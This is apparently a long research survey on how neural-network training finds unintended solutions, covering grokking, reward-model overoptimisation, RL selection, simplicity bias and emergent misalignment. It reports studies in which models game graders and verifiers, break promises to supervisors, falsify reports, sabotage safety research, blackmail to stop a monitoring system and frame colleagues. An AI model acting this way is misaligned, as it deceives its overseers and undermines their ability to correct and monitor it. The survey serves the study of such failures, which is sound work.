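This trend is less clear than it looks. From 30 to 300 training images, SGD's lead shrank in all six comparisons, but from 300 to 600 it grew in three of them, though by less than the variation between runs. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods improve. On digits, the smallest random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two digit networks but fell for all three clothing networks.

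The study tested only binary weights, which need a special training method, and used only 1% of the 60,000 training images in the digit collection. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

Gradient methods can also do worse than random draws because they move too fast. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports that in experiments on grokking (delayed generalisation), gradient-based optimizers can trap networks in solutions that do not generalise, much as rapid cooling turns a liquid into glass. The networks with the most volume had an even larger advantage here than in earlier work. An experimental optimizer based on the Wang–Landau method removed the delay without limiting the size of the weights. In these tasks, the optimizer's path seems to be responsible for the memorising solution.

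### A guarantee for randomly drawn networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random networks generalise under certain conditions. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, whose weights come uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit n training examples. Suppose that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the right answers. Then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of new inputs that the large network gets wrong is, with high probability, at most about

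wdWD / n

For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has over 9 million parameters. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can do the task, wdWD is 300,000. The guarantee therefore requires well over 300,000 examples, but possibly far fewer than the number of parameters in the larger network.

The proof compares the volume of weight settings that copy the small network with the volume of those that fit the data but are wrong on at least a fraction t of all inputs. Ten units in each layer of the large network can copy the small one, while strongly negative biases keep the other 990 at zero. The weights on the connections out of those 990 units can then take any value, because they are multiplied by zero. This frees 990,000 of the million weights between one layer and the next, so the copies occupy a large volume. A network that is wrong on at least a fraction t of inputs fits n random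 examples with a probability of at most e^(−tn). As n grows, the volume of such networks that still fit the data therefore shrinks until it is much smaller than the volume of the copies.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to wrong labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is at least of order Wε, where W is the network's width. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. The bound also rises with width, so it cannot explain why wider networks often do better. Madhow and Wang describe random drawing as an unrealistic learning rule, which they study to isolate the effect of the network's design.

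The theorem also doesn't rule out shortcuts. It covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, and a small network that relies on the background may be right on all of those inputs.

### Which results conflict

Chiang and colleagues and Peleg and Hein disagree about the same type of experiment, and the problem with the starting weights favours Peleg and Hein. Many of the other differences are between results for separate regimes. Alexander and colleagues keep the data fixed while width grows without limit. Madhow and Wang's guarantee requires the data to outgrow the network, so its bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out in the limit that Alexander and colleagues study. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD matched Bayesian sampling more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, which fits Pakman's explanation. But Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width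 approximation does not apply to practical networks.

The results for network size follow no general rule. Wider random networks did about as well as narrower ones in Peleg and Hein's experiments, slightly better in five of Pakman's six comparisons, and no better than chance in Alexander's limit. Depth hurt random networks in Peleg and Hein's work and had mixed effects in Pakman's. It helped on Alexander's tables and, in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), on a small task of separating spirals.

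Results for larger training sets conflict. In the high-entropy study, typical random networks generally beat SGD, but with 600 images, Pakman's random networks were still 5 to 14 points behind trained ones. More data might reverse the order, or the difference might come from binary weights. Running both estimation methods on the same network and data would help decide between these explanations.

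### Why large language models are out of reach

Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M, one in 10^360,000,000, suggests that the chance of drawing a working language model at random is far too small for guess and check, though the total chance of drawing any equally good model is unknown. The Wang–Landau algorithm does not rely on lucky draws, but Pakman's version evaluated the network on the full training and test sets at each of hundreds of millions of steps. Adding suitable noise to SGD would in principle make it sample from the Bayesian posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long.

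*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured the volume around known solutions and found it was much smaller around "poisoned" ones, which fit the training data but do badly on new data. This is consistent with the volume view, but it does not show that SGD avoids these solutions because of their small volume.

A pretrained model makes random search more practical. *Iterative RandOpt* adds random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and keeps the copies that do best on a task. It combines their answers by majority vote, trains a single model to reproduce them, and repeats the process. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the method scored 92.9% and beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of computing. Good solutions must therefore be fairly common near the pretrained weights. But gradient descent found those weights,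 and keeping only the best copies is not the same as sampling every solution that fits.

### An experiment on shortcuts

These comparisons mostly measure accuracy on new examples of the same kind, so they do not show whether random networks use the same shortcuts as trained ones. The pictures of stars and moons would allow a direct test, because shape and position fit the training data equally well. With only a change of test set, researchers could use the Wang–Landau algorithm to count how many networks that fit the training data follow shape and how many follow position when the two conflict. For comparison, they could then train many networks on the same pictures with different seeds, batch sizes and update rules.

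If volume determines which rule networks learn, the share of trained networks that follow position should match the share of random ones and hardly change with the optimizer. If 90% of random networks follow position but only half of the trained ones do, the optimizer's path must affect which rule they learn. Researchers could make a similar comparison with a pretrained language model by fitting one copy to ambiguous examples with SGD and another with random changes to its weights, then testing both on cases where the possible rules disagree.

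## Does more training reach more unintended solutions?

A longer run gives a policy more chances to try rare strategies, including ones its designers never considered. If a strategy has probability p of appearing in any one rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 1% for 10,000 rollouts. For 100 million rollouts it is almost 100%, and the strategy appears 100 times on average.

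Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning on Beam lasted four weeks and used over 100 million rollouts, and that current training uses about a million environments. If 100 million rollouts were spread evenly over that many environments, each would get only 100. An exploit that works in just one environment, and that the policy tries there once in a million attempts, would then have a 0.01% chance of turning up. An equally rare exploit that works in every environment would turn up about 100 times.

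Once an exploit appears, how strongly training reinforces it depends on how the other rollouts score. Suppose training scores rollouts in groups of G, as Beam's did, and one rollout earns 1 while the rest earn 0. That rollout's advantage is √(G − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Training therefore reinforces rare exploits most strongly on tasks where honest attempts still fail. Rare exploits still spread slowly. By Reflection's log-odds equation, with a constant advantage, a behaviour that starts at one in a million takes about 9,000 times as long to reach half of all rollouts as one that starts at 1%.

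### Hide-and-seek over 380 million episodes

An early demonstration came from OpenAI in 2019. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Agents could lock an object in place so that the other team could not move it, but the reward did not mention objects. New strategies appeared in stages:

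| Episodes | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far from the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every spare box before building |

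The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage. Agents could ride boxes because they moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they were off the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it carried the box along. Agents also found other faults in the simulated physics. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the arena through the walls, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

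Box-riding would not have appeared if the run had stopped at 300 million episodes, but the number of samples only partly explains why it appeared so late. While the ramps were free, seekers had an easier way into the shelter, so box-riding became worth learning only after the hiders had locked the ramps away. A policy trained against a fixed grader has no opponent to change the problem, though new tasks or repaired loopholes could have a similar effect.

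### Training too long against a reward model

A policy trained against an imperfect reward model can find a good solution and then lose it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels, and then trained policies against those smaller models. As training continued, the policies' scores from the small models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

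They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when

log d = α/β − 1

At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the largest gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which is e (about 2.7) times the distance at which the gain is largest.

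Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. True reward peaks at d = 20, with a gain of 5.0, and returns to its starting value at d = 55. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves out to d = 55, with a gain of 10.9. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore lets training go much further before the peak, but true reward still falls eventually. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β, and a single α fit all of them. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy did not raise the true reward available at a given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early.

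The formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The "true" reward was also the output of a model. Still, the general pattern recurs in practice, as when Beam's rating collapsed under its first recipe.

### When more training replaces an unintended solution

In grokking, more training replaces an unintended solution with a general one. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in small transformers (*Grokking*, 2022). One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network was trained on half of all possible equations. It fitted these almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half. For most of the run, then, it had memorised its training data, which is the unintended solution, and it learned a general rule only later.

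Once the fit is nearly perfect, the gradient of the loss is tiny, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. This favours the general rule because memorising takes larger weights, as in Harwani's two hand-built networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues followed the change inside a small transformer learning to add modulo 113. The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the general mechanism formed alongside the memorised answers, but scores on new examples stayed poor and gave almost no sign of it. Those scores jumped only in the next stage, when weight decay removed the memorised part.

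The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles, which is not how people add. The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7. The number a then becomes a point on a circle at an angle of 360° × a/7, so 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. These angles add up to 463°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 103°, the position of 2. This is the right answer, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

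To add the angles, the network uses identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), which is largest when c is the right answer. The whole number k, called a frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 6 wind round the circle. For 5 + 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
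|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The score peaks at 2 for every frequency, but different wrong answers come close at different frequencies, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. This matters more when the modulus is large. With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies.

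Nobody designed this method, but it is correct for every pair of numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some networks instead learn a method based on the midpoint between the two points on the circle, and that small changes to the network or its starting weights can determine which method it learns.

More training does not always favour the general rule. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues argue that memorising needs larger weights with every additional example, whereas the weights a general rule needs stay the same size. Below a critical number of examples, memorising therefore needs smaller weights than the general rule. As they predicted, networks that had learned the general rule went back to memorising when the researchers continued training them on a small enough part of the data.

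### Reward-seeking in o3

Grokking ends with the intended answers because the training labels are right and weight decay penalises memorisation. In reinforcement learning, a longer run might teach the policy to do whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because it usually looks the same as doing what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader.

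The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. For a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote code. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of their programs that use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

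Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive Δ means that the code follows the grader more than the users.

The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model that learned of a European law favouring comprehensions concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want them too. The researchers also couldn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. Models do sometimes act on it, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

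To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, so this version may not have learned its new preference thoroughly.

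For each o3 checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or European law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. Of the four tests the researchers examined most closely, however, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

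They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
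|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

With more training, the model's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

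At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because both discuss honesty at length. The late checkpoint's 87% rate, however, is close to its rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, which would make sense if it had already assumed this.

Training on reward hacking also increased the gap in two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. According to the shorter account, the difference between the models matches Redwood Research's own view of how thoroughly each had learned to hack.

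The trend comes from a single run, and the measure can't distinguish between a model treating reward as an end and treating it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that continued reinforcement learning can strengthen an unintended solution without any visible fault in the model's behaviour under the usual grader.

### A replication that found no effect

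*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt did not reproduce the effect.

One possible reason is the amount of training. OpenAI has not published the size of the o3 run, but it was probably much larger than Olmo's. If reward-seeking grows gradually, a shorter run may not produce enough of it to measure. The models' starting points may matter too. Before any training on hacking, the gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2 for Kimi K2.5, so a model can go through a lot of ordinary training and still show almost no gap.

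The method also works only if the model's concept of its grader matches the one in the documents and the model remembers the documents while it writes code. Even with o3, recall was low on some tests. Vigji trained adapters (small sets of added weights), whereas the o3 experiment changed all of the model's weights. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the gpt-oss-120b experiments also used adapters.

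According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo mentioned that it was being evaluated. Other stages of training also affected the rate. These mentions were very rare in pretraining (about 1%), became much more common with supervised fine-tuning, collapsed during training on preferences and then increased again. A model can also mention a test without changing its behaviour to suit the grader. Repeating vigji's experiment on the version with the extra three weeks would help to show whether the amount of training explains the difference from o3.

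### Whether reinforcement learning adds new strategies

Some researchers doubt that longer reinforcement learning finds many new solutions. The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave language models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k). The trained models did better with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. On this account, training makes existing solutions more likely but loses some others.

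A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores higher with one attempt per problem, 60% to 5%, but the original scores higher with 64 attempts, 96% to 60%.

Success after many attempts can be luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning, so luck can't explain all of their result.

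A second reply is that the runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It penalised the policy for moving away from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with the current policy. On some tasks, the original model failed every attempt, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original model did worst. However, a few hundred failures do not prove that the original model lacks a strategy. A strategy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each attempt would be absent from all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

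The disagreement is partly about what counts as "new". A strategy that the original model would produce once in a million attempts is already within its range, but someone who tests the model 1,000 times probably won't see it. Training on 100 million rollouts can find that strategy and make it common. For designers worried about unintended behaviour, this is much the same as if training had invented the strategy.

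Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result. It could work forwards from the start or backwards from the end. The researchers first trained it on supervised examples of one method or both, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

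All three versions began at about 80% on short problems. On longer ones, the version that had only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and the one that had only the backward method at about 50%. The version that had both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suits which problem and partly by making fewer mistakes within each method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any run, but the runs were small. Each had at most 1,000 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, or 256,000 attempts in all. A method with a one-in-a-million probability per attempt would have had at most a 23% chance of appearing in a given run.

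Larger models provide indirect support for selection. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), Cai, Cao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed a model's weights by 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. They reduced the reinforcement-learning change in each table of weights to its strongest single pattern, a table of rank one, and scaled it up to the size of the full change. On average, this recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Such a simple change looks more like adjusting existing abilities than building new ones. But the researchers measured accuracy on reasoning tests, so the parts they discarded could contain a rare exploit or a habit that the tests don't measure.

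Reflection reports that in Beam's training, too, the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning affected both where reinforcement learning began and how fast it progressed. Successive versions of that checkpoint raised the expected win rate against a fixed rival from about 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning started.

If training mostly selects among strategies, longer training should also narrow their range. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied runs in which accuracy rose and then fell abruptly. They count two rollouts as the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both respond alike to updates from the remaining rollouts. They prove that, under certain conditions on step size and rollout length, common training methods end up putting almost all of the probability for a given problem on one strategy. They also prove that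 a model needs some minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate, so training that keeps reducing the number eventually makes accuracy collapse.

The collapse occurred in two families of models under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Prompting the model with several methods for each problem and keeping any one from dominating prevented the collapse. Krishnamurthy's model did not collapse when it came to use one method more than the other for each type of problem, perhaps because both methods remained in use across the set. Beam's rating did not collapse under its final recipe either. Long training therefore risks collapse but does not always cause it.

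Selection can produce unintended solutions without giving the model any new ability. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes tasks in which a model should find a logical rule that explains some examples. After reinforcement learning, models stopped looking for rules and instead listed the right label for each example, and the automatic checker accepted these lists. Any capable model can write such a list before reinforcement learning.

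If unintended strategies are usually present at the start, developers could look for them by sampling the model before training. A sample of 10,000 rollouts has a 95% chance of including any given behaviour that occurs at least once in about 3,300 rollouts. A training run of 100 million rollouts has the same chance of including a behaviour 10,000 times rarer, so sampling beforehand would find only the more common strategies.

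It would also miss anything that training creates on tasks the original model could not do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines why models' written reasoning sometimes drifts into strange or seemingly meaningless language. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose when reinforcement learning targeted behaviour that the original model could not already produce. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. Training that pushes a model further past its existing abilities may therefore make its reasoning harder for people to read, and unintended strategies in that reasoning harder to notice.

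## Are simple and general solutions the intended ones?

Simplicity bias, the preference for simple solutions, favours the intended rule only when no simpler shortcut fits the training data. In grokking, it leads training from memorised answers to the intended rule. In CoinRun, it probably leads away from the intended goal, because an agent can run right without recognising a coin. Generalisation likewise helps only where designers want the behaviour, and language models can extend bad behaviour far beyond the examples that taught it.

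### When the simplest cue wins

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated an extreme version of the harmful case. Its data sets contained several cues, each sufficient to classify every example, but some simpler than others. One set joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the cues among the test examples. Shuffling all the complex cues left the AUC at 1.00, while shuffling only the simplest cue cut it to about 0.5, the score for guessing. The networks therefore relied entirely on the simplest cue. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for different optimizers.

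These data sets were partly artificial, because researchers had no general definition of a "feature" and had to build the simple and complex ones themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that, even with balanced training data, a network may perform worse on one group than another just because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

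### Tasks that need complex functions

The preference for simplicity comes partly from the network's design, so researchers can change it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, did this by learning the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve the network's results on separate validation data. Each round started from new random weights and a new sample of examples, so the final function would also work in other training runs.

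One way to measure the complexity of a trained network is to add up how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples, then average this total variation over many pairs. An output that climbs once from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, while one that climbs to 1 and drops back to 0 three times has a total variation of 6.

For image classification, the search found functions very similar to those already in common use, and accuracy barely improved. The learned functions helped much more when the networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a continuous scale. On this task, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can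 change the right answer abruptly, and networks biased towards simple functions have difficulty learning such abrupt changes.

Teney and colleagues also steered networks towards different image features in data with shortcuts. But the outer loop's preference has to come from the validation data, so designers still need examples for which the shortcut and the intended rule give different outputs.

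### What learning theory guarantees

Classical learning theory does justify a preference for simplicity, but for simple classes of models rather than simple individual models, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. Suppose designers choose M classifiers in advance and test them all on n random examples. The chance that any of them has a true error rate more than ε away from its error rate on those examples is at most

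2M e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 classifiers, 3,000 examples and a margin of 5 percentage points, the bound is about 0.06%. It depends on the number of classifiers and would be the same if all 1,000 were extremely complicated.

Modern networks can compute so many functions that guarantees of this type become useless. Recent explanations instead rely on a property of the model that training finds, such as its small norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling this property "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like a familiar principle.

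Even an accurate and widely applicable pattern may be unwelcome. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the example of a superhuman model that has learned from its data that humans make comparatively poor decisions. It might sideline human input without openly contradicting it.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of unwanted generality in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as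 educational.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. The paper produced the effect with new data sets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. It did so in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and by training a single rank-one adapter.

A model could fit such data by giving harmful answers only in the field it was learning about. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one. They found the general solution much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

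A version of the two-weight example suggests why. Let a model's tendency to give harmful answers be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 3 for every question and x₂ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice trains the model on the input (3, 1) with target 1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent ends at (0.3, 0.1), which gives an output of 0.9 on non-medical questions. The narrow solution, (0, 1), fits the training data equally well and gives 0 on non-medical questions, but it is about three times as far from the starting weights. If x₁ were only 0.5, gradient descent would end at (0.4, 0.8), and the output on non-medical questions would be 0.2. How much the harmful tendency spreads therefore depends on how strongly the model represents what the questions have in common.

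In this example, adding harmless answers to non-medical questions means that only the narrow solution fits the data perfectly, but gradient descent approaches it slowly. The outputs on both kinds of question first settle near 0.5, and the remaining error then shrinks about 38 times as slowly. Researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment in real models. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially when the prompts are longer.

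*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also searches for less harmful solutions by training a model on risky financial advice with 29 different step-size schedules. None of them gave better behaviour elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence that the optimizer's path is not the explanation, though the changes were mild and covered only one model and one data set.

The same researchers fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore cause part of the effect by weakening earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

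### A malicious persona or closeness to the training data

One popular explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that harmful examples bring out a malicious one. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to toxic personas, and strengthening these patterns increased misbehaviour across a wide range of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, cites this finding as supporting evidence.

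Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that ordinary generalisation explains the effect better. They used models' internal activity before harmful fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. The two-weight example has the same property, since its output on a new question depends on how much the question overlaps with the training input. But Li and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the network layer where it was strongest, so harm on a single prompt is less predictable.

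They also found that rewriting training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing a direction of internal activity associated with misaligned answers cut the rate of such answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. But in a model trained on insecure code, removing the corresponding direction raised the rate to 15.3%. That would be surprising if both kinds of training had simply brought out the same persona.

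Another experiment compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm for each.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Prompted to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The prompted versions show almost no trend when averaged over the four models, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona explanation. But the individual models differ widely, and the two Olmo versions have nearly identical correlations. A persona that arises from fine-tuning might also be stronger in familiar contexts, so both explanations could be partly right.

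Measurement problems make the dispute harder to settle. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the lengths of the training responses. When the researchers equalised those lengths, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper, from November, describes the reason for the broad spread as still contested.

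### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar spread. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the misconduct began at about the same point in training as the hacking.

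MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the spread by stating in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. The models still hacked, but they did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and prompts that hinted at possible exploits. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. They then measured misalignment in simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its role. The hacking models' combined scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. However,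 Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

The two-weight example can be extended to cover inoculation by adding the permission as a third feature, present only in training. If its value is 9, the training input becomes (3, 1, 9), and the output on unrelated questions without the permission falls from 0.9 to about 0.1, because most of the change goes into the weight for the permission and less goes into the weight that affects every question. The educational framing of insecure code may have worked in the same way.

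Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and kept to this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Other invented documents that linked hacking to particular ethical stances did lead hacking models to adopt those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents add new associations more reliably than they override old ones, such as the link between hacking and misalignment.

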